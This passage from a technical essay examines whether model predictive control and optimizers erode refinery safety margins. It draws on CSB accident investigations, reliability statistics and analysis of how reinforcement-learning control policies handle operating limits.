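A count of trips and alarms before and after MPC would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. The data probably exist, because the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to monitor how often each safety function is called on and why, according to Grone. *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety* (2012) applies part of its method to alarm data from an industrial cat cracker. Pariyani, Seider and colleagues report there that several months of operation produce about a million paths through event trees, which trace how each abnormal event passed through the layers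 of protection. A refinery could run the same analysis on data from before and after it installed MPC, but it would have to allow for changes in feed and for the repairs that usually accompany such a project.

### Where independence runs out

If the controller and the trip share a sensor, one fault can stop both from working properly. If the regenerator's thermometer reads 5 °C low, MPC runs the unit too hot, and a trip set at 745 °C that uses the same thermometer doesn't act until the real temperature reaches 750 °C. A trip with its own accurate thermometer still acts at 745 °C, and the two readings differ, which gives somebody a chance to notice the fault. When the failure of a shared device could create a situation that requires the trip, the 2003 standard allows sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

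Separate sensors don't make two systems fully independent. HSE's *Control systems* notes that control, alarm and protection systems may share displays, logic, utilities and management. The 61508 Association reported in 2017 that integrated systems with separate logic processors on a common network were increasingly common, but that systems running both control and protection in one processor were still rare. It warned that when one team engineers and maintains both systems, the company has to take more care to keep that work independent. Otherwise, a misunderstanding about how hot a vessel can safely get could affect both the operator limit and the trip setting.

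People can also bypass a trip, often for a good reason such as testing it while the plant runs. The 2003 standard requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure that alerts the operator to any bypass. If staff bypass the one-in-100 trip for just 1% of the year, less than four days, they roughly double its average probability of failure, from 0.01 to 0.02. The effect is worse if they bypass it during startups or upsets, when the plant is most likely to need it.

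Running closer to the trip point may also make bypassing the trip more tempting. A sensor that briefly reads 35 °C too high would shut down a regenerator running at 712 °C but not one at 703 °C, and each false shutdown interrupts production. Managers might respond by fixing the sensor, but they might instead raise the trip point or tolerate longer bypasses, both of which weaken protection.

There may be no trip that protects against slow damage. Steel ages faster at 712 °C, but this places no demand on a trip set at 745 °C, so the demand-rate calculation gives the faster ageing a risk of zero. An alarm set at 730 °C doesn't help either. Inspectors have to find the damage during shutdowns, and engineers then have to replace the steel or lower the operator limit.

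## Do accident investigations show optimizers eroding margins?

On April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, found that hydrogen had slowly cracked the steel (*Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger*, 2014). The exchanger was below its design temperature when it burst, and the pressure never got high enough to open its relief valve.

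Of the six refinery accidents compared below, Anacortes comes closest to the slow loss of safety margin that critics of optimizers fear. The CSB did not blame MPC or RTO in any of its 40 key findings, although investigators might not have noticed if an optimizer had contributed.

### How the Anacortes exchanger lost its margin

The exchanger was part of a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulfur from naphtha, an ingredient of gasoline. Six exchangers in two banks of three used heat from the reactor's products to warm the incoming feed. Deposits built up in the tubes, so roughly every six months workers took one bank out of service for cleaning and kept the other running to avoid shutting down the whole unit.

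When operators brought a clean bank back into service, the exchangers often leaked and occasionally caught fire, so operators stood by with steam hoses. The written procedure called for one operator outside, but seven people were there that night. At 12:30 a.m. the middle exchanger in the other bank, which had been running throughout, burst and released hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500 °F (260 °C).

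At high temperature and pressure, hydrogen atoms move into steel and react with its carbon to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to get out, and their pressure opens tiny fissures that join into cracks. To avoid this, refineries rely on the Nelson curves, which George Nelson first drew in 1949 from the industry's experience of failures. For each type of steel, a curve gives the highest temperature considered safe at a given hydrogen pressure.

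The curve for carbon steel was wrong. The CSB used a computer model to estimate conditions on ten days between 2007 and 2010 because there were no thermometers between the exchangers. It had to assume how the deposits were distributed, but the model matched the measured outlet temperatures with an average error of 2.5%. The estimates for the hottest part of the rupture were just below the curve, and those for the coldest damaged part were 70 to 120 °F below it. The CSB also learned of at least eight recent refinery incidents in which hydrogen had reportedly damaged carbon steel below the curve.

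The protective margin therefore shrank without anyone changing a limit. In February 2008 the same bank's tube outlet temperature rose 100 °F in ten minutes to 681 °F, and the exchanger survived. Two years later it burst under milder conditions, after the outlet temperature had risen about 75 °F in three minutes, which was typical when the neighboring bank was starting up. The CSB concluded that this rise probably explains why the exchanger failed when it did, but did not cause the failure.

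### The economics of running near the curve

Several commercial decisions affected the exchanger, although it is hard to say how much each contributed. The unit's capacity had grown 64%, from 24,800 barrels a day in 1972 to 40,550, but more flow does not necessarily make an exchanger hotter. Longer runs between cleanings probably raised the middle exchanger's temperature, because deposits in the first exchanger reduced how much heat it removed from the reactor's products before they reached the middle one.

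In 1999 Shell's specialists prepared a damage review for Tesoro, which had bought the refinery from Shell the year before. They wrote that in many older units it was "economically attractive" to run reactors and exchangers right up to the hydrogen-attack limits, but that this required very close control and monitoring, with frequent inspections. The refinery had no thermometers on the two middle exchangers and never inspected them for hydrogen attack.

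Its procedures made this easy to miss. Staff had to keep temperature records for equipment running within 25 °F of the curve, but they could not tell whether the exchangers were that close without measuring the temperature. Reviewers instead relied mainly on design figures. They also thought stainless steel lined the whole shell of each middle exchanger, but it lined only the hottest of four sections.

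In *CSB Responses to Public Comments on Tesoro Draft Report*, the CSB argued that measurements would have shown part of these exchangers running above the curve, and would probably have led the refinery to act. This is plausible, but the part above the curve was the lined section, which hydrogen had not damaged, and the section that burst was below the curve. Measurements would have helped only if the refinery had responded to a warning about one section by inspecting or replacing the others, and the CSB considered inspection for this kind of damage unreliable.

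An optimizer that always obeyed its limits would have had the same problem. Suppose the refinery had installed thermometers and set an MPC controller to keep the steel 25 °F below the curve. The controller could have done so for decades while the steel cracked. If it had also raised the exchanger's temperature from 80 °F below the curve to 25 °F below, it would have sped up the damage, but an investigator would still have found that it never exceeded its limit.

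The CSB describes advanced process control as part of the repair. Tesoro installed new exchangers made of more resistant steel, with more instruments and a control system to keep conditions milder and minimize fouling. It also arranged the exchangers in a single bank, so staff now have to shut down the whole unit to clean them, which sacrifices some production for safety.

### A thinning pipe at Richmond

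On August 6, 2012, a pipe carrying gas oil from the crude column began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that workers were still looking for the source, with the unit running, when the pipe ruptured. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the CSB.

Sulfur compounds in the oil had thinned the pipe's wall. The CSB explained in *In Cooperation with Cal/OSHA, CSB Releases Technical Report on Chevron 2012 Pipe* that the rate of this corrosion depends on temperature and the oil's sulfur content. Its draft interim report charts the percentage increase in sulfur content in the stream this pipe carried. Higher-sulfur crude usually sells at a discount, and a refinery's choice of feed can affect how long its pipes last.

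A pipe that can safely lose 5 mm of wall and corrodes by 0.1 mm a year lasts 50 years. If the refinery switches after 20 years to an oil that corrodes the pipe twice as fast, the remaining 3 mm lasts 15 years instead of 30. The temperatures and pressures shown in the control room can stay the same throughout. If an optimizer influenced the choice of oil, it would more likely be the planners' linear program, which helps decide what crude to buy, than the MPC controller on the column.

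Chevron's own specialists had warned about the corrosion. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, employees made at least six recommendations between 2002 and 2011 to inspect the piping more thoroughly or replace it with better steel, but management did not carry them out. *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire Notes Company Failed to ...* argues that if Chevron had followed this advice, it would have replaced the pipe years earlier and could have prevented the accident. The CSB's chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, blamed corporate decisions rather than corrosion, as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB draft report says neglect led to Chevron Richmond refinery fire*.

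Richmond is therefore good evidence that people can let a protective margin shrink even after being told about it, but weak evidence about optimizers, because managers could have ignored the six recommendations whether or not the refinery used an optimizer.

### Six accidents compared

Corrosion also caused the June 2019 accident at Philadelphia Energy Solutions, when a pipe elbow ruptured. Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Report Says Ruptured Pipe Elbow Led to Philadelphia Refinery Fire* (2019) reports that the piping was more than 40 years old. The rupture led to the release of over 5,000 pounds of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, according to *CSB Releases Final Report into 2019 PES Fire and Explosion in Philadelphia* (2022). The CSB's full report, *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022), lists the need to recheck old equipment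 when engineering standards change as one of its main issues.

The other three accidents happened while the units were starting up, idling or already in trouble. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, workers overfilled a distillation tower during start-up, and the explosion killed 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists malfunctioning instruments, a failure to set effective operating limits, several rounds of budget cuts, and procedures that no longer matched what people did. Snook's term for that last mismatch is practical drift.

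The February 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's Torrance refinery happened on a cat cracker. Hydrocarbons flowed back into the air side of the unit and ignited in a device that removes catalyst dust with sparking electric plates. The controller at Burnaby was working to prevent a similar reverse flow when it lowered the riser temperature for 14 hours. The Torrance unit, however, was idle while staff prepared it for maintenance, the CSB found. A valve meant to keep air and hydrocarbons apart in normal operation could not do so in this idle mode, according to *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion*.

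Nobody had set safe operating limits for running the unit this way, or criteria for shutting it down, as Oil & Gas Journal reported in *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*. The refinery had also reused an old exception to its procedures without enough analysis and had kept equipment in use beyond its safe life, according to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

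In September 2022, liquid naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas system at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and collected in a drum. It then escaped and caught fire, and two employees died. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that trouble had begun in several units almost 24 hours earlier. The refinery had identified the risk of overflow in its hazard studies, but the CSB found that its safeguards, including safety instrumented systems, did not prevent it. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not developed new safety measures.

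| Accident | State of the unit | MPC or RTO running? | What had shrunk or failed | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2005 | Start-up | Unlikely | Protection against overfilling a tower | No effective limits, faulty instruments, budget cuts |
| Anacortes, 2010 | In service beside a start-up | Unclear | Strength of the exchanger's steel | Hydrogen attack below the accepted limit, with no temperature measurements |
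| Richmond, 2012 | Running, with a known leak | Unclear | Thickness of the pipe wall | Sulfur corrosion and recommendations that managers did not follow |
| Torrance, 2015 | Idle | Unlikely | Barrier between hydrocarbons and air | No limits for the idle mode, a reused exception, worn equipment |
| Philadelphia, 2019 | In service | Unclear | Thickness of a pipe elbow | Corrosion of old piping |
| Toledo, 2022 | Upset lasting almost a day | Unclear | Protection against liquid overflowing into the fuel gas system | Ineffective safeguards and no new measures after an earlier incident |

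The answers about MPC and RTO are inferences from the state of each unit. Engineers normally build MPC models for a running unit, so a controller would probably have been off during the start-up at Texas City and while the cracker at Torrance was idle. Operators often switch MPC off during upsets too, but they may not have done so at Toledo.

The CSB prints the main safety issues on the cover of each report, and none of the six covers lists an optimizing controller. This is only modest evidence that optimizers were not involved. Each cover lists only four or five issues, and a controller that had run a pipe 10 degrees hotter for 15 years would probably be counted under "mechanical integrity", which is on three of the covers.

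An optimizer could most plausibly have contributed at Anacortes, Richmond and Philadelphia, where metal weakened over years of operation. Its contribution would also be hardest to detect in these cases, because damage builds up during normal running, when optimizers are usually on, but the equipment may not fail until someone starts up the unit next to it. The number of accidents that happen with MPC switched off is therefore weak evidence of whether MPC helped cause them.

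### Can a controller respect limits on slow damage?

Refineries try to prevent this sort of damage with integrity operating windows. Each window sets a range for a variable such as temperature, pressure or sulfur content. Within that range, equipment should deteriorate slowly enough for inspection and repair to keep up. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance, API RP 584, grades the limits by how quickly someone has to act after the plant crosses one.

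In its Anacortes report, the CSB also evaluated the program Tesoro had by then. The company's windows covered 51 kinds of damage, but staff had to revalidate them only every ten years, twice the interval for legally required hazard studies. Tesoro's standard did not call for a review of incidents elsewhere in the industry, and its procedure for approving plant changes did not require a check of the windows. The damage reviews used to set the windows still had no rule about where their temperatures and pressures should come from, so someone could again have used design figures.

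A window can become a limit in an MPC controller if instruments measure the variable, or the software can calculate it, and the controller has a model of how its own moves affect it. It is unclear how often refineries do this. The hydrogen limit shows how it might work. Suppose that near the usual operating point the safe temperature is 500 °F at a hydrogen pressure of 200 units and 480 °F at 300 units. A straight line through these points gives

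T + 0.2p ≤ 540

where T is the temperature and p the hydrogen pressure. Engineers could calculate the left-hand side every minute and treat it as an ordinary CV. To stay 25 °F below the curve, they would change 540 to 515. None of this was possible at Anacortes, where nobody measured T, and it would not have corrected the curve.

The limit would also need a suitable place in the constraint ranking. Engineers could reasonably rank a corrosion limit below a product specification, because exceeding the corrosion limit for an hour does almost no harm, while missing the specification for that long can spoil a tank of gasoline. But if the two conflicted every day for ten years, the corrosion damage could be serious.

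Even a controller that stays within the operating window can damage the steel faster than people expect. Suppose the rate of damage doubles with every extra 20 °F, and an exchanger under manual control spends half its time at 440 °F and half at 480 °F. If the rate at 460 °F is 1, the rate is 0.5 at 440 °F and 2 at 480 °F, for an average of 1.25. A controller that holds the exchanger at 460 °F reduces the damage by a fifth. But if the refinery uses the steadier control to run at 480 °F all the time, the rate is 2, or 60% more than under manual control.

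All three ways of running stay within a window with an upper limit of 480 °F. MPC makes this steel age faster if it raises the average temperature by more than 20 × log₂(1.25), or about 6 °F, and slower if the rise is smaller. Real damage may not follow such a simple rule, but defenders and critics of MPC could estimate the effect at a real refinery. They would need only the temperature records from before and after the refinery installed the controller and a reasonable estimate of how damage varies with temperature.

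One solution is to limit the total damage over a year as well as the temperature at any moment. In this example, engineers could allow 1.25 units of damage a year, the amount the exchanger took under manual control. MPC predicts only minutes or hours ahead, so a person or a slower program would have to compare the running total with the allowance and lower the temperature limit when damage was building up too quickly.

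### How much would a clean record prove?

Suppose investigators had never attributed an accident to an optimizing controller. To see how reassuring this would be, imagine 3,000 controllers that have each run for 20 years, or 60,000 controller-years in total. If each controller causes accidents by eroding margins at a constant rate of r a year, and the accidents are independent, the probability of seeing none in N controller-years is

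P(0) = e^(−rN)

The usual 95% upper bound is the accident rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rN = 3, so r is 3/60,000, or 0.00005 accidents a year for each controller. A clean record therefore could not rule out 0.15 accidents a year across 3,000 controllers, or about one every seven years.

The calculation also assumes that investigators recognize every accident of this kind. If they recognize only one in ten, the true rate could be ten times higher and the record would look the same. The table shows the bounds for records with zero, one and three attributed accidents.

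| Attributed accidents | Upper bound per controller per year, if all are recognized | Fleet-wide accidents at that rate | Fleet-wide accidents if one in ten is recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | One every 7 years | 1.5 a year |
| 1 | 0.00008 | One every 4 years | 2.4 a year |
| 3 | 0.00013 | One every 2.6 years | 3.9 a year |

One in ten is only an illustration, and nobody can calculate the true fraction from accident reports alone. The fraction is probably higher for sudden failures, such as a controller opening the wrong valve and flooding a tower, because the control system's records would show that the valve opened minutes before the accident. For a pipe that has corroded slightly too fast since the 1990s, the fraction could well be lower than one in ten.

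Assuming a constant rate is a more basic problem when the damage is slow. The Anacortes exchanger failed after about 38 years. Suppose running closer to a limit shortens an exchanger's life from 60 years to 40. No exchanger would fail in its first 20 years, with or without MPC, so 3,000 controllers observed over those years would yield 60,000 controller-years of data with no failures. The failures would begin in year 40, by which time the refinery may have replaced the controller twice. Detecting the shorter life would therefore require 40 years of data from at least some of the exchangers.

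The 60,000 controller-years include time when operators had clamped controllers or switched them off, so those controllers were not pushing anything toward a limit. If such time made up half the total, the upper bound per year of real exposure would double to 0.0001.

These bounds show how large a problem could exist without appearing in the record. They are not evidence that MPC causes accidents at these rates. The true rate could be zero, and MPC might prevent more accidents than it causes. Even if investigators recognized every accident MPC caused, lowering the bound to one accident in 100,000 controller-years would require 300,000 controller-years without an attributed accident, which would take 3,000 controllers a century.

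### Loss statistics and the missing comparison

Comparing accident rates between similar units with and without MPC would avoid the need to attribute each accident to a cause. A higher rate in units with MPC would suggest a problem even if investigators had never mentioned a controller. However, the familiar statistics don't allow this comparison. The insurance broker Marsh publishes a list of the industry's largest losses, which includes only plants that had such a loss. Oil companies report rates of process safety events, but a rate for a whole company or industry mixes units with and without MPC.

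Some incident counts also depend on publicity. In 2012 the CSB tracked 125 significant incidents at the country's roughly 150 refineries. It counted an incident as significant if it disrupted the national energy supply, caused serious injuries or received a lot of media attention. A fire near a city might therefore be counted when a similar rural fire would not.

The trend in accidents over time does not show whether MPC eroded safety margins, because other factors could explain it. MPC spread through refineries in the 1980s and 1990s, and the Washington State process safety rules that applied at Anacortes date from 1992. A later fall in accidents could be due to any combination of the new rules, better inspection and better control, while a rise could be due to ageing equipment.

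Even a good comparison might miss a sizable effect. Suppose serious accidents happen once in 1,000 years on each unit, and researchers follow 3,000 units with MPC and 3,000 without it for 20 years. They would expect 60 accidents in the group without MPC. If MPC raised the risk by 20%, they would expect 72 in the group with it. Chance alone would typically make the difference between the groups vary by about 11 or 12 accidents, so they could easily mistake a real increase of 20% for chance. If MPC doubled the risk, they would expect 120 accidents in the group with it, and the effect would be hard to miss.

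So a study of this size could rule out that MPC is very dangerous, but not that it is moderately harmful or moderately helpful. There may also not be 3,000 similar refinery units without MPC, because the units that never got it are probably smaller, older or less profitable.

### Finding out after an accident

Investigators could learn more from each accident if they routinely checked when the optimizer was on, which variables it could move, and how its limits had changed over the years. They could then compare the equipment's average temperature before and after MPC was installed, and estimate how much longer the metal would have lasted under the old conditions. If MPC had shortened a pipe's life by a fifth, that might be worth reporting even if corrosion and poor inspection were the main causes.

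This would require records covering the whole period of damage. The CSB found that the Anacortes refinery installed its computerized control system in 2002 but did not measure all the variables needed to model the exchangers until 2007. The CSB could therefore reconstruct conditions for only about the last three of the exchanger's 38 years, and the steel's temperature is unknown for most of the time it could have been losing strength.

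## How does a reinforcement-learning policy handle limits?

An MPC controller uses the current operator limits every time it plans a move. A reinforcement-learning (RL) policy is usually optimized during training, then runs the plant as a fixed formula that turns measurements into valve positions or setpoints. That formula may not include the limits.

### How training works

Suppose engineers want a policy for the regenerator of a cat cracker, where the operator limit is 718 °C. They would normally begin with a simulator, because trial and error on the real unit could wreck it. The policy is typically a neural network that starts with random weights, so its early actions are more or less random. At each step it receives the simulated temperatures and flows and returns an action, such as 2% more air. The simulator calculates what happens next, and a reward function scores the result, perhaps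 as the profit for that minute minus a penalty if the temperature is above 718 °C. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

The quantity it tries to maximize is the expected total reward,

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a minute, a violation five hours from now counts for about 5% as much as one that happens immediately. Damage to steel that appears after ten years counts for practically nothing, unless engineers charge for it in the minute that causes it.

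*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on continuous control mostly uses actor-critic methods. These train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each action, and use its estimates to improve the policy. Engineers can then run the policy in the plant without the critic, the reward function or the simulator.

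### A penalty in the reward

A reinforcement-learning policy usually learns about a limit through a penalty subtracted from its reward when it crosses the limit. Specialized methods for handling constraints exist, but Brandner and Lucia (2025) say in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* that in practice these mostly amount to such penalties.

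A penalty lets the policy choose its own back-off. Suppose a measurement varies normally around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy keeps the average a distance d below the limit. Each unit of back-off costs 1 in lost production, and a violation costs 100. The policy that earns the most minimizes

d + 100 × P(violation)

The best d is about 2.7, which puts the measurement over the limit 0.33% of the time. Suppose the value of throughput doubles, so that each unit of back-off costs 2, and engineers retrain the policy with the new price but leave the limits unchanged. The best d falls to about 2.4, and violations more than double, to about 0.7%.

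Doubling the penalty to 200 would restore the old back-off, but someone would have to remember to adjust it whenever prices changed. Bloor and colleagues warn that suitable penalties can be hard to find and don't guarantee that the policy will respect the limit.

Soft limits in MPC can trade violations for profit in much the same way. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) gives an example in which a controller may plan to exceed a concentration limit of 2.4 moles per liter, but only up to a fixed maximum excess and at a penalty for each unit. Suppose the penalty is 3 per unit and crossing the limit earns 2. The controller stays at 2.4. If prices double, crossing earns 4, and the controller goes all the way to the maximum excess. (A controller that settles its ranked limits before it considers profit avoids this trade in its steady-state step.)

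In the MPC controller, the limit, the maximum excess and the penalty are separate numbers that an engineer can read and change. In an RL policy, the same numbers would have influenced thousands of network weights during training, leaving no setting to edit. Neither method ensures that the real plant stays within the limit. *GP--RL--MPC* notes that a soft constraint on the predicted concentration does not guarantee this once disturbances affect the plant.

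### A cap on expected violations

Engineers can also give the policy an allowance of violations instead of a price for them. The policy then maximizes its reward subject to

expected violations ≤ κ

where κ is the allowance. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A common training method still attaches a penalty to violations but adjusts it automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds the allowance and lowering it while the policy is under.

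With a cap of 1% in the back-off example, the policy uses the full 1%, because backing off further would cost money. It settles at a d of about 2.33, and the automatic penalty settles at about 38. If the value of throughput doubles, the penalty rises to about 75 and d stays the same.

| Rule | Cost of a unit of back-off | Back-off d | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.33% |
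| Penalty of 100 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| Cap of 1% | 1 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Cap of 1% | 2 | 2.33 | 1% |

A cap on violations therefore protects the safety margin from price changes, at least in training. In this example, the cap allows more violations than the penalty did only because it was set at a generous 1%.

The more serious weakness is that the cap applies to an average. If the cap is one minute over the limit per batch, a policy can meet it by staying within the limit for 99 batches and spending 100 minutes above it in the hundredth. Unless the engineers also account for the size of each violation, a minute at 1 degree over the limit counts the same as a minute at 50 degrees over.

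Bloor and colleagues distinguish "statistical safety", meeting limits on average, from "hard safety", meeting them at every step. They say that process plants typically need hard safety but that the standard methods mainly provide the statistical kind.

Results on simulated robots suggest that these methods are also inconsistent. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared three established methods on seven tasks, and their reported probability of safe behavior ranged from 0.33 to 1.0. Reward alone can hide the problem. In the robot simulations in *CAPSULE* (2026), one of the competing methods got a higher reward on a hopping task because it ignored the safety limits.

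### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation directly:

P(measurement within its limit) ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 1% at each step, the back-off in the example is again 2.33. But if a batch has 100 steps and the variation at each is independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance down to 1% would take a back-off of about 3.7. An engineer who approves "99% safe" needs to know whether the figure applies to each step or to the whole batch.

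A policy can learn to meet such a constraint by training against a tighter limit. If the real limit is 718 °C, engineers might train against 715 °C, a back-off of 3 °C. They would then simulate many runs, count how many cross 718 °C, and adjust the back-off until few enough do. Bloor and colleagues describe one method that searches for the back-offs and the policy together, and another that uses larger back-offs where a learned model of the process is less certain.

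*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows how much this can help, although it tests an MPC that learns its model from data, not an RL policy. In simulations of a semi-batch process, a version that applied the limits only to its average prediction violated them significantly. Large violations continued in later batches, even though the data by then included examples of the actions that caused them. A 95% chance constraint reduced violations by a factor of 10 to 100, with none in the first batch across 20 simulations. The safer controller improved more slowly, but both versions had converged by about the seventh batch.

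The probability is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. If the measurement's real standard deviation is 1.2 instead of the modeled 1, a back-off of 2.33 lets it exceed the limit 2.6% of the time instead of 1%.

### Filters that correct actions at run time

A run-time filter sits between the policy and the plant and changes unsafe actions before they take effect. Suppose the filter lets the regenerator's temperature rise by at most a quarter of the remaining distance to its limit in one interval. If the limit is 718 °C, the temperature may rise by 1 degree at 714 °C and by a quarter of a degree at 717 °C. If the policy proposes an air flow that would add 3 degrees at 714 °C, the filter looks for the nearest air flow that would add only 1 degree. Control theorists call this kind of rule a control barrier function.

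This kind of filter puts the operator limit back into the running controller. An operator can change the limit from 718 to 712, and the filter will apply it at the next interval without retraining. The filter works much like MPC with a very short prediction horizon, and it also needs a model to predict what each action will do. A policy that constantly pushes against the filter would hold the plant near its limit, much as MPC does.

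Other filters learn what to correct. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), Durkin, Stolte and colleagues from Imperial College London and Shell trained a network to predict a cost for each combination of plant state and action. When the policy proposes an action, the filter moves it in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. For example, if the predicted cost of an action a is (a − 4)² and the policy proposes 7, the slope at that point is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the filter subtracts 0.6 and sends 6.4 to the plant. The researchers designed the network so that the cost in each state is a bowl-shaped function of the action, which prevents the correction from getting stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest.

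They tested the filter on a simulated polymerization reactor that has to start up and switch between product grades. The baseline was a set of simple feedback controllers with randomly chosen tunings, and scores ran from 0 for the worst baseline run to 100 for the best. A policy that only imitated the baseline controllers averaged 39.5 without the filter and 71.3 with it. A policy trained by offline RL, which learns from past records alone, averaged 92.0 without the filter and 92.3 with it. During start-up, the filter slightly lowered the offline RL policy's average score but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1.

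None of these numbers counts limit violations. The filter is designed to reduce the distance of temperature and polymer concentration from their setpoints. It contains no explicit limit, although the reaction runs away at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 degrees above the temperature setpoints. Durkin and colleagues say that such an objective could include limits on pressure, flow or temperature, but they did not test this. The corrections also made the imitating policy overshoot early in a grade change, and the researchers had to tune the step size to control the overshoot.

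They also compared the bowl-shaped network with an ordinary one trained on the same data. The ordinary network predicted costs much more accurately, but the bowl-shaped one gave steadier control, so an engineer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the worse filter. The two networks' outputs often differed on whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature.

### Safety during training and afterwards

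A trained policy that stays within its limits may have violated them many times during training. Bloor and colleagues treat safety in training and safety in deployment as separate requirements and say that process plants typically need both.

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, tried to avoid dangerous exploration by starting from MPC. Engineers can solve a small linear MPC problem in advance for every possible state. The solution divides the states into regions, each with its own simple formula and set of limits in force. Braniff and Tian built a network that reproduces these formulas exactly, added small trainable networks that contribute nothing at first, and then continued with ordinary RL training.

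One test used a simulated reactor based on a real accident. Above 480 K, a second reaction produces so much heat that the temperature can rise uncontrollably. In 50 training runs each, one version of a standard RL policy crossed this limit once and another crossed it nine times, despite a penalty of 100,000 for doing so. The policy that started from MPC never crossed it.

The policy with nine violations ended with a lower average cost (604) than the policy with one (664). Braniff and Tian suggest that crossing the limit so often may have helped it learn, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly on a reactor. The policy that started from MPC had an average cost of 94 before any RL training and 92 after it. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from the MPC solution, and RL training reduced the cost by about 2%.

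Durkin and colleagues avoid exploration by training on historical data, partly because accurate simulators are expensive and most processes don't have one. However, the data may contain little information about untried actions. Suppose three untried actions are each worth 10, and the critic estimates their values at 8, 10 and 13. The policy chooses the action estimated at 13. In general, it tends to choose actions that the critic has overestimated. Offline methods counter this by keeping the policy close to the actions in the data or by deliberately lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

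Old records are also a poor way to check a new policy before using it. The standard calculation weights each past decision by how likely the new policy would have been to make it. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always respond to the same situation in the same way, so the records provide no useful evidence wherever the new policy would act differently. Years of data from an MPC controller might therefore be of little use for judging a policy that runs the unit differently.

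### What an operator can do with each controller

The table compares an ordinary MPC controller with a policy whose limits entered only through penalties in training.

| Question | MPC | RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new limit take effect when an operator enters it? | Yes, at the next interval | No, someone has to retrain the policy |
| Can staff see which limits are active? | Yes, from the shadow prices | Not directly |
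| Can staff learn which limits give way first? | Yes, if engineers have ranked them | Only by testing |
| Can staff predict the next moves? | Yes, the controller calculates a sequence | One move easily, later ones with a simulator |

Suppose inspectors find a weak spot in the regenerator, and the operator lowers its temperature limit from 718 to 712 °C. MPC uses 712 in its next calculation and starts lowering the temperature, if higher-ranked limits allow it. The RL policy continues as before because none of its inputs has changed. Engineers might add 6 degrees to the temperature it receives, so that it responds to 712 °C as if it were 718. But if the policy also uses that temperature to set the oil feed rate, the feed rate will change too.

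Finding the active limit is harder because a policy returns an action but no shadow prices. Engineers can change each measurement slightly and see how the action responds, but this shows only which measurements affect the action, not which limits do. The ordinary policy in Braniff and Tian's reactor test had 67,329 adjustable numbers for a single control input. Their MPC-based network is easier to interpret because each region still corresponds to a known set of active limits, although further training can change what the controller does inside a region.

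To find out which limits a policy will break first, someone has to simulate conflicts between them. Twenty limits make 190 pairs, and the result for each pair might depend on the feed rate or the weather. RL can include a ranking, and Bloor and colleagues mention a fermentation study with objectives ranked by priority. But if engineers use the ranking only in training, an operator can't change it during a shift.

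Brandner and Lucia argue that an action from a directly trained policy gives no information about the policy's future decisions. This is true of the action alone, but engineers can forecast those decisions by running the policy against a simulator. MPC's own sequence is also only a forecast, since the controller recalculates it at every interval. However, MPC always produces a forecast, while the policy needs a separate model that the plant may not have.

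### Is MPC any easier to understand?

Engineers can investigate an upset much more easily afterwards if the controller was MPC rather than an RL policy, even though an operator might find both equally baffling at the time. Many operators already find MPC opaque, and they clamp it or switch it off when its moves make no sense to them. But researchers could still explain the 14-hour fall in riser temperature at Burnaby, because the software had recorded each variable's limits and status. The equivalent records for an RL policy would contain measurements and actions, with nothing to connect an action to a limit. MPC's advantage is smaller where the controller relies on many hand-tuned weights instead of a ranking.

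A policy can also take limits as inputs. Bloor and colleagues describe goal-conditioned RL, in which the policy receives the current setpoint along with the measurements and trains on many setpoints. Engineers could treat an operator limit the same way and vary it between 700 and 725 °C during training. The policy would then probably respond sensibly if an operator entered 712 °C, but it might not at 690 °C, which is outside the training range. Nothing in the policy's structure guarantees that it will keep the process within the limit, even for values inside that range.

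Training a policy to handle many limits at once is harder. The column at Slovnaft has 58 limits, and even if each could take only three values, there would be about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of these, so engineers would have to trust the network to work well on the rest. MPC needs no training on a new combination because it solves the problem with whatever limits it receives.

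### Using RL to tune a controller that people already understand

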